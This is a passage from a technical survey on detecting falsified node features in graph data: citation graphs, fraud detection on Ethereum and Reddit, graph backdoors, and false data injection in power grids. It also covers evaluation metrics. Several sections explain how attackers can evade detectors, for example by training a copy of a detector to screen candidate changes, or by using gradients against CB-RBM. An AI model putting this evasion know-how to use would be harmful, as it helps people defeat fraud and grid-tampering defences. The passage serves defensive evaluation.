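The other false entries remain visible, however. Suppose an attacker adds six related words to a paper. When the model predicts one of them with a tenth of the entries hidden, the chance that all five others are visible is about $0.9^5$, or 59%. Hiding half of the entries lowers that chance to about 3%, but it also hides half of the genuine words that the model needs for a good prediction. The defender could instead hide the entire row and predict it only from the neighbours, so that false words in the row could no longer make one another seem plausible. But this would also remove all evidence about which words belong together, and the model would have nothing to predict from if the paper had no links.

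Hiding entries doesn't remove the bias against present words either, and it may raise the residuals of genuine words because the model can no longer copy them. The method helps only if genuine words are easier to predict from the rest of the data than false ones, but Nettack's co-occurrence check selects false words that fit the rest of their row.

### HideNSeek's feature scorer

A more recent scorer for single entries, the learnable feature scorer (LFO), appears in an appendix to *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes HideNSeek, a measure of how noticeable an attack is. HideNSeek uses a trained model to score every edge, and an attack counts as noticeable if the scores separate the attacker's edges from the original ones. The paper mostly covers edges, partly because there are few feature attacks to study, but the appendix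 uses LFO to extend the measure to features.

The version that Jo and colleagues tested is an autoencoder that takes the observed feature matrix and produces a matrix of the same size. Unlike MAGNET's autoencoder, it doesn't take the links as input. Each output $f_{ij}$ estimates how likely the entry is to be genuine, so low values are suspicious.

Since nobody knows which entries are false, the training labels are provisional. All nonzero entries count as positive examples, including any that an attacker added, and a random sample of the zeros serves as negative examples. In each round, the training procedure ranks the positive examples by their current scores and keeps only the top $k$%. Following the recipe for edges, the model then minimises the cross-entropy

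$$-\sum_{(i,j)\in T_p(k)}\ln f_{ij}\;-\sum_{(i,j)\in T_n}\ln\big(1-f_{ij}\big),$$

where $T_p(k)$ contains the remaining positive examples and $T_n$ the sampled zeros.

The filter is another way to address memorisation. It removes doubtful-looking entries from the training error, which puts less pressure on the model to reproduce them. It is likely to remove rare genuine words too, and it can keep a false word that fits the rest of its row. For edges, Jo and colleagues leave the negative examples unfiltered because deleted edges are a tiny share of all unlinked pairs. Deleted words are likewise a tiny share of Cora's 3.8 million zeros.

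Sampling the zeros also raises the typical prediction. With as many zeros as nonzero entries, a model with no information about individual papers would output 0.5 for every entry instead of 0.0127. The number of sampled zeros is adjustable. In principle, changing it has little effect on how the present words rank against one another, because it multiplies all the predicted odds by the same factor.

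Jo and colleagues compared LFO with a score based on Nettack's co-occurrence test. For that score, they rebuilt the word graph without the entry being examined. They attacked Cora with Metattack and with a 2020 feature attack called RWCS. They report AUROC, averaged over five runs, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered entry looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

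| Attack | Score | 4% attack rate | 8% | 12% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWCS | co-occurrence | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.626 |
| RWCS | LFO | 0.769 | 0.895 | 0.935 | 0.940 |
| Metattack | co-occurrence | 0.715 | 0.736 | 0.751 | 0.765 |
| Metattack | LFO | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.943 |

The trained scorer did best in every case, by a wide margin. The co-occurrence score performed close to chance on the smallest RWCS attack and was moderately useful against Metattack. The comparison doesn't include a residual like MAGNET's, so it doesn't show whether the filtering and the sampled zeros improve on an ordinary autoencoder.

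An AUROC of 0.944 is less useful in practice than it sounds. It means that, on average, 5.6% of the clean entries in the comparison look more suspicious than an altered one. For edges, Jo and colleagues compare only pairs that have a link before or after the attack. If they did the same for features, the comparison leaves out nearly all the zeros, and about 2,800 genuine words on Cora still rank as more suspicious than a typical altered entry. These attacks were also large. If the attack rate is a percentage of the nonzero entries, as it is of the edges in the rest of the study, 4% is nearly 2,000 altered entries, whereas Nettack needs about six.

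The RWCS changes may also have been easy to detect. Jo and colleagues list RWCS among the attacks that put continuous values into binary features, which makes the changes "blatant and easily distinguishable". They don't say whether they rounded its changes to 0 or 1 for the experiment. If they didn't, checking the matrix for values other than 0 and 1 would have found every altered entry except those that happened to be 0 or 1, with an AUROC close to 1, higher than LFO's at every attack rate. Metattack is a fairer test because it flips binary entries, although the experiments cover only Cora.

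For edges, Jo and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection. The attacker generates four times as many candidate edges as the budget allows, then adds the ones that raise the noticeability measure least. Against older measures based on simple graph statistics, this reduced noticeability by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. Noticeability fell less under HideNSeek's edge measure.

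The feature experiments include no such attacker, but the method would be easy to apply to features. With a budget of six changes, an attacker could generate 24 candidate words and keep the six that LFO rates as most likely to be genuine. Training LFO requires no secret data, so anyone who can read the feature matrix can train a similar copy and test the candidates on it before the attack.

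## What can be detected when only whole nodes are scored?

Most detectors for tampered graphs give each node a single score. As the Cora example at the start showed, combining a row's residuals into one number can hide a single altered entry. Node scores still work well against some attacks, and sometimes the defender only needs to know which nodes are suspect.

### How a sum hides one altered entry

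A common way to turn a row of residuals into a node score is to add up their squares:

$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the normal spread of the residuals for feature $j$. Suppose a node has 1,433 continuous features and the scaled residuals of clean entries follow independent standard normal distributions. The score of a clean node then averages 1,433, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times1433}\approx54$. A defender who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean nodes would set the threshold at about 1,522.

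An attacker changes one entry so that its scaled residual is 5. Only about one clean row in 1,200 contains a residual that large, but the change adds only about 24 to the node's score. That is less than half a standard deviation, so the chance of a flag rises from 5% to about 12%. If the defender instead scores the node by its largest residual, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is about 4.1, so the detector always flags the node.

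The sum does better when the attacker makes many small changes.

| Row | Flagged by the sum | Flagged by the largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 5% |
| One entry with a residual of 5 | 12% | 100% |
| 200 entries, each shifted by one standard deviation | 97% | 20% |

Real residuals aren't independent. A paper on an unusual subject has many large residuals at once, so the sums for clean papers vary more than in this calculation. This makes a single altered entry even harder to detect.

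Early work on detection was mostly about altered links. Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, proposed two tests. One gives each node a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The other is a kernel two-sample test, which checks whether members of two groups resemble their own group more than the other. Such a test can pick up changes too small to notice at any one node. But the defender has to choose the group beforehand, and a positive result doesn't show which members the attacker altered. *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also deals with links and leaves feature changes for future work.

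### Do a node's features fit its neighbourhood?

*Feature-Context Consistency* describes CB-RBM, a detector that measures how well a node's features fit those of its neighbours. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network whose hidden units are either on or off. The network assigns an energy to each input, and training lowers the energy of normal inputs. The defender trains the network on nodes they presume to be legitimate, such as accounts that nobody has reported for some time.

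The model takes the node's features $x_i$ and a summary of its neighbourhood, called the context:

$$c_i=s\odot\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(i)}x_u .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. For each feature, $s$ contains the sign, $+1$ or $-1$, of the correlation across the training nodes between a node's own value and its neighbours' average. These signs allow for neighbours that normally differ.

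Flipping a tenth of these signs at random raised the false positive rate from 5% to 19.1% on a graph of Ethereum wallets and to 11.6% on a graph of Reddit users. Flipping a quarter raised it above 93% on both. Re-estimating the signs from unlabelled nodes brought the rate back to 5%.

Each hidden unit $j$ receives a signal $a_j$ from the node's features and a signal $\hat c_j$ from its context:

$$a_j=w_j^\top x_i+b_j,\qquad \hat c_j=(U_j^\top c_i)\,\sigma(g_j^\top c_i).$$

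Here $w_j$, $U_j$, $g_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights. The function $\sigma$ returns a number between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate that can shut out an unfamiliar context. The score, called the Context Boost, is

$$\mathrm{CB}(x_i,c_i)=\sum_j\big[\mathrm{softplus}(a_j+\hat c_j)-\mathrm{softplus}(a_j)\big],\qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z).$$

The score is how much the node's energy, suitably averaged over the hidden states, falls when the model takes the neighbours into account. Suppose a unit gets a signal of 3 from the neighbours. If the features also activate the unit, with $a_j=2$, the unit adds 2.88 to the score. If they don't, with $a_j=-4$, it adds only 0.30. A node therefore scores high when its features and its neighbours activate the same units, and the detector flags nodes with low scores. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of a held-out set of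 legitimate nodes.

The score is a sum over hidden units that each mix all the features, so a defender cannot afterwards inspect a separate term for each entry, as they could with a sum of residuals.

### Results for injected nodes

The Ethereum graph has 153,477 wallets with 38 transaction statistics each, and 1,127 are labeled as phishing. The Reddit graph has 10,984 users with 73 features each, mostly measures of their language, and 366 are banned. The researchers simulated four attacks, all using nodes new to the network.

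| Attack | Features of the new node | Context of the new node | AUROC, Ethereum | AUROC, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | fraudulent | random numbers | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Feature camouflage | legitimate | random numbers | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Sybil | fraudulent | includes 50 decoys with nearly legitimate features | above 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Relation camouflage | fraudulent | includes the ten best-connected legitimate nodes | 0.976 | 0.973 |

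Relation camouflage is the hardest of the four to detect because links to popular legitimate nodes make the attacker's context partly genuine. At the 5% threshold, CB-RBM caught 96.8% of these attackers on Ethereum and 88.2% on Reddit. In another experiment on Ethereum, raising the share of fraudsters among the supposedly legitimate training nodes from zero to 10% lowered the detection rate for relation camouflage from 80.5% to 39.0%.

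The first two rows of the table probably overstate the detector's performance, because the context is random numbers instead of an average over real neighbours. Scoring the labelled fraudsters with their real neighbours gave an AUROC of 0.84 on Ethereum and only 0.54 on Reddit, little better than guessing. On YelpChi, a graph of restaurant and hotel reviews where fake reviews fit their surroundings about as well as honest ones do, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.79 for three of the simulated attacks.

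CB-RBM's clearest advantage is that its threshold stays useful as the data change. The researchers moved all features by small random steps, recalculated the neighbours' averages and kept the model and threshold fixed. After 20 steps, CB-RBM wrongly flagged 5.2% of legitimate wallets and 8.4% of legitimate Reddit users. DOMINANT, an older detector based on reconstruction errors, wrongly flagged 99.0% and 43.2%. A defender who scores entries by autoencoder residuals could also get many false positives when the data change. On real Ethereum data from 2017 and 2018, CB-RBM's false positive rate never exceeded 5%.

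Changes to the edges are harder to handle. Adding 50% more edges raised the rate to 37.3% on Ethereum and 34.6% on Reddit, but resetting the threshold on current unlabelled nodes brought it back to 5%.

The researchers also tested an attacker with full access to the detector, who used its gradients to adjust the features and context of real fraudsters. On Ethereum, the AUROC fell from 0.90 when each value could change by up to 0.01 to 0.66 when it could change by up to 0.5. On Reddit, it fell to 0.42 at a limit of 0.1 and to 0.07 at a limit of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.07 means that a randomly chosen fraudster looks more legitimate to the detector than a randomly chosen honest user 93% of the time. The test somewhat favours the attacker, because changing the context by an exact amount requires control over the neighbours' features or the links.

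### Why edited nodes are a different problem

In all four simulated attacks, the attacker injects a new node and cannot edit the nodes around it. CB-RBM mainly detects that such a node lacks a normal neighbourhood. If an attacker instead falsifies one entry of an established account, the account keeps its neighbours, so most of what the detector checks stays the same.

In one experiment close to this case, researchers paired fraudulent features with a legitimate context and measured a combined score, the detection rate multiplied by the share of legitimate nodes that the detector does not flag after drift. On Ethereum, the combined score was 0.111, compared with 0.078 for legitimate features in a legitimate context, where there is nothing to detect, and 0.942 for fraudulent features in a random context. The detector thus barely detected the fraudulent features even when all 38 came from a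 fraudster, and a single false value would presumably be harder still to detect. On Reddit, the combined score was 0.632, perhaps because the language features distinguish fraudsters better than transaction statistics do.

CB-RBM's high AUROC figures are therefore no evidence that it can find altered entries, or even the nodes that contain them.

### Finding nodes with a backdoor in their features

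Backdoor attacks on graphs provide better evidence, because some of them edit existing nodes. The attacker plants a trigger in some of the training nodes and relabels those nodes with the class that the trigger should later produce. SPEAR, a 2025 attack, changes the values of selected features and leaves all links unchanged.

Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, look for nodes whose features don't match their neighbourhood. Their method, CoGBD, trains a graph autoencoder on the poisoned graph to predict both a node's own features $x_i$ and the combined features $m_i$ of its neighbours. The node score is

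$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2,$$

where hats mark predictions and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. The third term compares the node itself with the neighbourhood that the model predicts for it. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. When it trains the final classifier, it removes the links of flagged nodes without labels and discourages the classifier from learning the labels of the others.

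In the next table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours. Attack success is the share of nodes with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. SPEAR changes 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever is more.

| Graph | Features changed per node | Similarity, clean nodes | Similarity, poisoned nodes | Attack success, undefended GCN | Attack success, CoGBD |
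|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | about 29 | 0.176 | 0.121 | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Pubmed | 10 | 0.264 | 0.089 | 92.8% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 10 | 0.320 | 0.310 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 5 | 0.814 | 0.085 | 96.6% | 0.0% |

On all four graphs, CoGBD found every node that SPEAR had poisoned, and the classifier's accuracy on clean nodes changed by less than one percentage point. RIGBD, an earlier defence that looks for nodes whose predictions change when links are removed, left SPEAR with a success rate of 62% on Cora and at least 90% on the other graphs.

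However, many of the flagged nodes are clean. The training part of OGB-arxiv, a citation network, has about 135,500 nodes, so CoGBD flags about 4,060 of them to find 565 poisoned ones, and its precision can't exceed 14%. On Cora, it flags about 65 nodes to find 40 poisoned ones, so its precision is at most 62%. Pan and Chen acknowledge that precision can be low, and they reduce the damage by weighting each flagged node based on its score.

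Even with a trigger of size one, CoGBD found 89.9% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. Detection was easier than expected from the earlier calculation, partly because OGB-arxiv has only 128 features, so each one counts for more in the sum. The changes were probably also large, since altering five of 128 values can hardly reduce the similarity from 0.814 to 0.085 unless the new values are big compared with the rest of the row. A simple range check on each column might therefore have found some of them, and CoGBD might have missed more nodes if the changes had been smaller.

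Larger attacks can be harder to detect. When the attacker poisoned 1,017 nodes on OGB-arxiv instead of 113, the share of poisoned nodes that CoGBD found fell from 99.1% to 76.6%, even though CoGBD could still flag four times as many nodes as the attacker had poisoned. This is probably because the autoencoder trains on the poisoned graph and learns a trigger that appears often enough.

Pan and Chen also prove that effective backdoors lower the average similarity between poisoned nodes and their neighbours. However, they assume that the direction in which the attacker must push the features conflicts with the neighbourhood on average, so the proof does not cover an attacker who picks features that suit both the target class and the neighbours.

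The first term of CoGBD's score is a sum of squared entry residuals, so a defender could check which features contributed most to it for a flagged node. SPEAR selects its trigger features by their importance across the whole graph, so the same features would probably stand out in many flagged nodes. Pan and Chen report results only for nodes, so it is unclear how often this would identify the trigger.

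### False data in power grids

In a power grid, finding the altered node nearly identifies the altered entry, because each node has only a few features. The nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect, and their features are measurements such as active and reactive power. If a 300-bus grid has two measurements per bus, identifying the bus the attacker tampered with narrows the search from 600 entries to two. In Cora, identifying the altered node still leaves 1,433 entries to check.

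Grid operators already use residuals to find faulty meters. They estimate the state of the grid, meaning the voltage at every bus, by choosing the state $v$ that best explains the measurements $z$:

$$\hat v=\arg\min_v\,(z-h(v))^\top R^{-1}(z-h(v)).$$

The function $h$ gives the measurements that physics predicts for a state, and $R$ describes the meters' normal errors. A large difference between $z$ and $h(\hat v)$ indicates a bad measurement. In a false data injection attack, the attacker tries to avoid such differences by changing several measurements together so that they exactly match the predictions for some other state.

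Suppose two equally reliable meters at opposite ends of a power line both read 50 megawatts, ignoring losses. If an attacker changes one reading to 80, the best estimate is 65, and both meters have a residual of 15. The test detects a problem but can't identify which meter is wrong. If the attacker changes both readings to 80, the residuals are zero. A complete attack would also have to adjust other measurements to match.

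Researchers have therefore trained graph networks to recognise these attacks from examples. Labels are easy to obtain because researchers can use the grid's equations to simulate both normal operation and attacks. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for generating attacks that evade the residual test, along with datasets for others to use. *Joint Detection and Localization of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021) describes what it calls the first graph network to both detect and locate an attack.

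*Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (Abdulin and Narimani, 2026) describes a model that predicts which buses in a power grid an attacker has compromised. Each bus has a label of 1 if it is compromised and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts all the labels at once. If it marks any bus as compromised, it reports an attack on the grid.

Averaging over neighbours could blur the difference between an attacked bus and the healthy ones beside it. To prevent this, the model feeds the original measurements back in at every step:

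$$X^{(t+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde L X^{(t)}W+X^{(0)}V\big),$$

where $\tilde L$ is the scaled adjacency matrix, $W$ and $V$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is here an activation function. The model also learns a separate set of numbers for each bus, which helps it to tell similar buses apart. This suits a grid, where the buses stay the same, better than a citation network that keeps gaining papers.

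Abdulin and Narimani tested the model on standard grids with 14 and 300 buses, using real demand data from New York. They report high accuracy in both detecting and locating attacks. *Graph Machine Learning*, an August 2026 review of graph learning for power systems, describes similar successes for other detectors, including some that also use changes over time.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated attacks are. Abdulin and Narimani assume that an attacker can reach only part of the grid, and *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) similarly assumes that attacks affect regions of connected measurements. A detector trained on such examples may learn to rely on neighbouring buses being compromised together, and could then miss an attacker who controls a few meters that are far apart. Cora has no comparable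 equations for generating realistic papers, so simulated attacks there would have to start from observed rows, and the model would learn only the attack methods the defender thought of.

### When the entry matters

Flagging a node without identifying its false features is enough when the whole node is suspect, or when the defender can discard the node or check all of its features. If a fraudster created an account, the platform will want to suspend it, whichever of its features are false. A researcher with thousands of training papers can leave out a few dozen. A grid operator can send someone to inspect every meter at a bus.

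Knowing which entry was changed matters when most of the row is genuine and the defender still needs the row. If an attacker changes one figure in an honest customer's record and the bank discards the whole record, the bank also loses the correct figures, and the customer may lose access to a service. Anyone reviewing the case also needs to know which figure to check.

A defender can score nodes first and then search only the flagged rows for perturbed entries. If an entry detector wrongly flags one clean entry in a thousand, checking the 65 rows that CoGBD flags on Cora produces about 93 false alarms, compared with about 3,100 for the whole training graph. The real number would probably be higher than 93, because the flagged rows are the most unusual ones. The search also misses any perturbed entry in a row that the node score doesn't flag. An indirect attacker who adds one false word to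 each of three neighbouring papers may leave all three node scores within the normal range.

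## How should entry-level detection be measured?

Nearly every entry in a feature matrix is unaltered, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise many more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.1% of Cora's 3,880,564 entries, or about 3,880, and a detector finds 60% of them but also flags 1% of the clean entries. It flags about 2,330 altered entries and 38,770 clean ones, so its precision is about 5.7%. These rates are illustrative, although the 60% matches the recall Zhou and colleagues report for MAGNET on Cora.

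With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and altered share $\pi$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The next table keeps $r$ at 60% and $f$ at 1% and changes only the size of the attack. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half the flags would be correct.

| Altered entries | Share of the matrix | Precision | False positive rate for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
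| 38,806 | 1% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 3,881 | 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| 6 (a typical Nettack budget) | 0.00015% | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

Accuracy, the share of entries that the detector classifies correctly, is useless here. In the 0.1% example, the detector is 99.0% accurate, and a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### Choosing a metric

Recall and precision describe a detector at one threshold, while AUROC and average precision describe the whole ranking. To get the average precision, we go down the ranking, compute the precision each time we reach an altered entry, and average these values. Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring entries that are altered.

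Three hypothetical detectors show how much the choice matters. Detectors A and B both flag the 41,100 entries of the 0.1% example. A ranks them in random order, while B puts all the altered ones first. Both rank the unflagged entries at random. Detector C, which needs no training, gives every 1 in the matrix the same high score and every 0 the same low score, and breaks ties at random. The example for C assumes that the attacker only added words.

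| Detector | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC | Average precision | Precision among the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.80 | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| B | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 100% |
| C | 79% | 0.99 | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Recall and AUROC hardly distinguish detectors A and B, yet a reviewer who checks 1,000 entries would find about 57 altered ones with A and 1,000 with B. Detector C has the best AUROC even though it can't distinguish words an attacker added from genuine ones. It scores well because 98.7% of Cora's entries are zeros, and the entry for an added word is never zero.

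C's AUROC also depends on which entries researchers compare. If they include only entries that were nonzero before or after the attack, all of those entries are now ones, so C gives them all the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5. An AUROC for entries therefore means little unless researchers report which zeros they counted.

Jo and colleagues prefer AUROC because it is robust to class imbalance. Its expected value doesn't change when altered entries become rarer, which makes it useful for comparing attacks of different sizes. But a defender's workload does change with rarity, and AUROC doesn't measure that. The formulas in their appendix for the true and false positive rates also divide by the number of edges ranked so far, instead of by the number of genuine or false edges. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied the formulas would get a different curve.

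Average precision depends on the fraction of entries altered. A random ranking scores about 0.1% when 0.1% of the entries are altered and 1% when 1% are, so researchers can't compare scores across attack sizes without giving this baseline. Precision among the top $k$ entries is the easiest measure to explain to someone who has to check them, but its maximum depends on how many entries the attack alters. With six altered entries, even a perfect detector scores only 6% among the top 100.

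### Where the ground truth comes from

Calculating recall requires knowing which entries were altered, and spot checks on real data won't provide that information. In the 0.1% example, the detector misses about 1,550 altered entries among 3.84 million unflagged ones, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged entries would probably find none. Researchers therefore alter a public dataset themselves and keep a list of the changes.

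One way to do this is attribute injection, the row replacement that Zhou and colleagues used to test MAGNET. They took the method from research on detecting anomalous nodes. On three larger graphs, they chose each replacement row from 500 random candidates instead of 100, which makes the replacement more extreme.

This tests whether a detector can detect that a paper's words don't fit its citations. It is a weak test of whether the detector can find a false entry in an otherwise genuine row, because little of the original row remains. In the earlier example, a 27-word row replaced an 18-word row with no words in common. A detector that only recognised the node as suspicious and then flagged all its words would have 100% precision and 60% recall on that row. It would look like a good entry detector even though it never distinguished false words from genuine ones.

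The replacement may also make the attacked node detectable without any model. If the other paper keeps its own row, as the description implies, the graph contains two identical rows, which a search for duplicates would find.

Row replacement favours detectors that compare a node with its neighbours over those that look for inconsistencies within a row. The copied row comes from a real document, so its words fit together, and a co-occurrence test would find little wrong with it. The benchmark therefore can't fairly rank the two kinds of detector.

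Metattack selects individual entries for the harm they do, so it tests whether a detector finds the changes an attacker would want to make. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the number of changes on each graph "to obtain a noticeable attack effect", which makes it hard to compare detection between graphs. Metattack also concentrated its changes in a few rows, so neither benchmark covers a handful of changes spread over several rows, as in an indirect Nettack attack.

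A useful control would flip random entries in the same rows, with the same numbers of additions and deletions. If the detector finds these as easily as the attacker's changes, choosing entries to harm the model didn't make the changes harder to detect. If it finds the random flips much more easily, a benchmark of random errors would overstate how well the detector works against attacks.

Small attacks also have to be repeated many times. One Nettack attack on a typical Cora paper alters six entries, so the detector's recall on that attack can take only seven values. Estimating a recall of about 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 altered entries, or 62 such attacks. More attacks are needed if the detector tends to find or miss all the altered entries in an attack together.

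The choice of target nodes matters too. Many studies follow Nettack's selection, which Ngo and colleagues criticise for including too few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues instead use 50 targets per run, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack. They take ten each from the most connected nodes, the least connected, those classified with the largest margins, those classified with the smallest margins, and a random sample. A similar spread would help in testing detectors, because an average over 20 neighbours is a steadier reference than a single neighbour's value.

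Ngo and colleagues also recommend a naive baseline. Their baseline attack picks nodes by their features and number of links, without using gradients. With one edge change per target on Cora, it caused errors on 13.2% of targets for an undefended GCN, compared with 26.3% to 32.1% for the other attacks. Against GNNGuard, the results were much closer, at 6.3% compared with 6.7% to 8.4%. For entry detection on binary data, detector C could serve as the naive baseline.

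### Setting a threshold without attack labels

The threshold has to be set using only information a defender would have, which rules out trying several thresholds and reporting the best one.

A defender who has a sample of clean entries can choose the false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, they set the threshold so that 1% of the clean scores exceed it. CB-RBM sets its node threshold from a sample of this kind. The sample has to resemble the rest of the data, and the detector must not have been trained on it, because a model that has memorised an entry gives it an unusually small residual.

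The size of the sample limits how strict the threshold can be. If the defender sets the threshold at the highest of $m$ clean scores, a new clean entry from the same distribution exceeds it with a probability of up to $1/(m+1)$. Reaching the 0.06% rate in the first table takes about 1,700 clean entries, slightly more than one Cora row. Reaching the rate for a six-entry attack takes more than a million clean entries, which means verifying about 750 papers, over a quarter of the dataset. The real requirement is higher because entries in the same row are related.

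The requirement is harder to meet if present words have their own threshold. Twenty verified papers contain 28,660 entries but only about 360 present words. With that few words, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be set for them is about 0.3%, which still means about 136 false alarms among Cora's genuine words.

Without clean data, the defender can assume that a certain proportion of entries has been altered and flag that many. At 0.1%, this means 3,881 flags. If the assumption is right, precision and recall are equal, because the number of flags equals the number of altered entries. Recall can't exceed 50% if the attacker altered twice as many entries as assumed, and precision can't exceed 0.15% if the attacker altered six. The rule also flags 3,881 entries when there has been no attack, so the defender can't use it to determine whether one took place.

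The defender can instead inspect a fixed number of entries, such as the 200 highest-scoring ones each week. This requires reviewers who can compare each entry with a reliable original, but no estimate of the attack's size. Each inspection also provides a label. If ten of the 200 entries are false, precision is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The inspections don't show how many false entries remain among the lower-scoring ones.

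### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Testing a detector against a fixed attack measures its recall against only that attack. A security claim must hold against the most effective attack within the budget, where recall can only be the same or lower. A fixed attack also tends to have patterns that a detector can exploit. If a researcher notices that Nettack often selects certain words and builds a detector around them, the detector will do well against Nettack, but an attacker who learns of it can choose other words.

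In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could get past ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs in image recognition. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, first presented in 2022, reports a similar test for graph defences. Mujkanovic, Geisler and their co-authors categorised 49 published defences, chose seven and designed an attack for each. A summary of accuracy across attack budgets was on average 40% lower under these attacks than under attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. In one setting, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 9%. An initial attack on one defence took half an hour to develop, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days.

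Those experiments changed only edges, but the attack on SVD-GCN suggests how to attack an entry detector. SVD-GCN also applies its low-rank approximation to the adjacency matrix, which filters out many false edges. The researchers used the diagonal entries $P_{jj}$ of a projection matrix to calculate how much of each possible change would survive the approximation, and steered the attack towards the changes that would. The low-rank residual for features has the same weakness for words with a $P_{jj}$ close to 1, so an attacker could calculate these values and prefer such words.

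More generally, an adaptive attacker looks for an altered matrix $X'$ that solves

$$\min_{X'}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f(A,X')\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert X'-X^*\rVert_0\le\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad s_{ij}(A,X')\le\tau\ \text{ wherever }\ x'_{ij}\ne x^*_{ij}.$$

The first condition limits the number of changed entries, which is the budget here, and the second requires that no changed entry be flagged. The attacker can enforce the second condition by discarding candidates that score above $\tau$, or can add the scores to the loss as a penalty and accept some detection in exchange for more damage.

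In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both strategies on an edge detector. They trained several classifiers to distinguish a graph's original edges from those an attack algorithm generated, and removed any edge that at least one classifier flagged. Attacks that avoided detection did much less damage, even to an undefended GCN. Li and colleagues suspect that more damaging changes are generally easier to recognise.

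If that holds for features, an adaptive attacker would have to choose between harm and stealth. The evidence is mixed, however. Nettack succeeds despite its co-occurrence check, and the adaptive edge attacks that Jo and colleagues tested evaded simple statistics while giving up little harm. How much harm an attacker must give up to stay hidden seems to depend on how much the detector has learned about normal data. A study should therefore report harm and detection together, because missing an attack that changes no predictions isn't a failure of the detector.

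Some researchers think such tests are unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same attacked graph, arguing that this is fair because a defender doesn't know how the corruption arose. Ngo and colleagues left out fully adaptive attacks because, in practice, neither side knows the other's model or strategy. They did aim one edge attack, PR-BCD, directly at the defended models, and reported only marginal differences from the version that used a stand-in model.

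It is reasonable to compare methods on a shared attacked graph, but the comparison doesn't show how secure any of them is. PR-BCD's small gain is weak evidence that adaptation doesn't matter, since the 2022 attacks often worked only after they were changed to target the specific defence. As with LFO, an attacker who can read the data can train a copy of any detector that uses only $A$ and $X$.

In a fair test of an entry detector, the attacker should know the method, its settings and the threshold. A keep-mask gives no useful gradient because a small change in a score usually doesn't change the mask, so the attacker needs to use the gradient of the underlying scores instead. The researcher then has to run the complete, unmodified detector on the altered matrix. In a poisoning test, the detector also has to be retrained on each altered matrix, since the false entries can change what it learns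 as normal.

Random seeds can make a detector look safer than it is. When the 2022 researchers attacked a defence called ProGNN, the changes they first found worked only if the defender trained with the same seed. They solved this by optimising the attack against several models trained with different seeds. They also tried several attacks and kept the strongest one for each budget.

The researcher should measure the false positive rate again on the attacked graph, because a false word can raise the scores of genuine entries at neighbouring nodes. An attacker might deliberately add false words to hide the real changes among the resulting false alarms.

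The budget also has a sensible upper limit. The 2022 paper proposes label propagation as a baseline for feature attacks because it uses only links and known labels. Once an attack makes the classifier less accurate than this baseline, the operator would do better to ignore the features.

Recent work has added little on features. *RGDM* (2026), which trains a classifier on a graph with added synthetic structure, acknowledges that attacking first and defending afterwards may not represent an attacker who knows the defence. Its adaptive test lets Metattack change the final graph, but the attack targets the links. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* covers feature attacks and proposes a probabilistic evaluation based on a classifier's expected robustness. An expected value can hide a rare but very effective attack, so a detector would still need a worst-case test. Ngo and colleagues ran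 feature attacks only on undefended models. The closest test is the one that attacked CB-RBM using its own gradients, but CB-RBM scores whole nodes, not individual entries. We found no adaptive test of an entry-level detector from 2025 or 2026.

### What a study should report

- The number of altered entries, with additions and deletions listed separately, and the number of rows that contain them.
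- Which clean entries the metrics include, especially how many zeros.
- Recall, precision and the number of false alarms at a threshold chosen without attack labels, and the data used to choose it.
- Average precision with its random baseline, and precision among the top $k$ for a realistic number of inspections.
- The same figures for a trivial detector, such as one that flags every 1.
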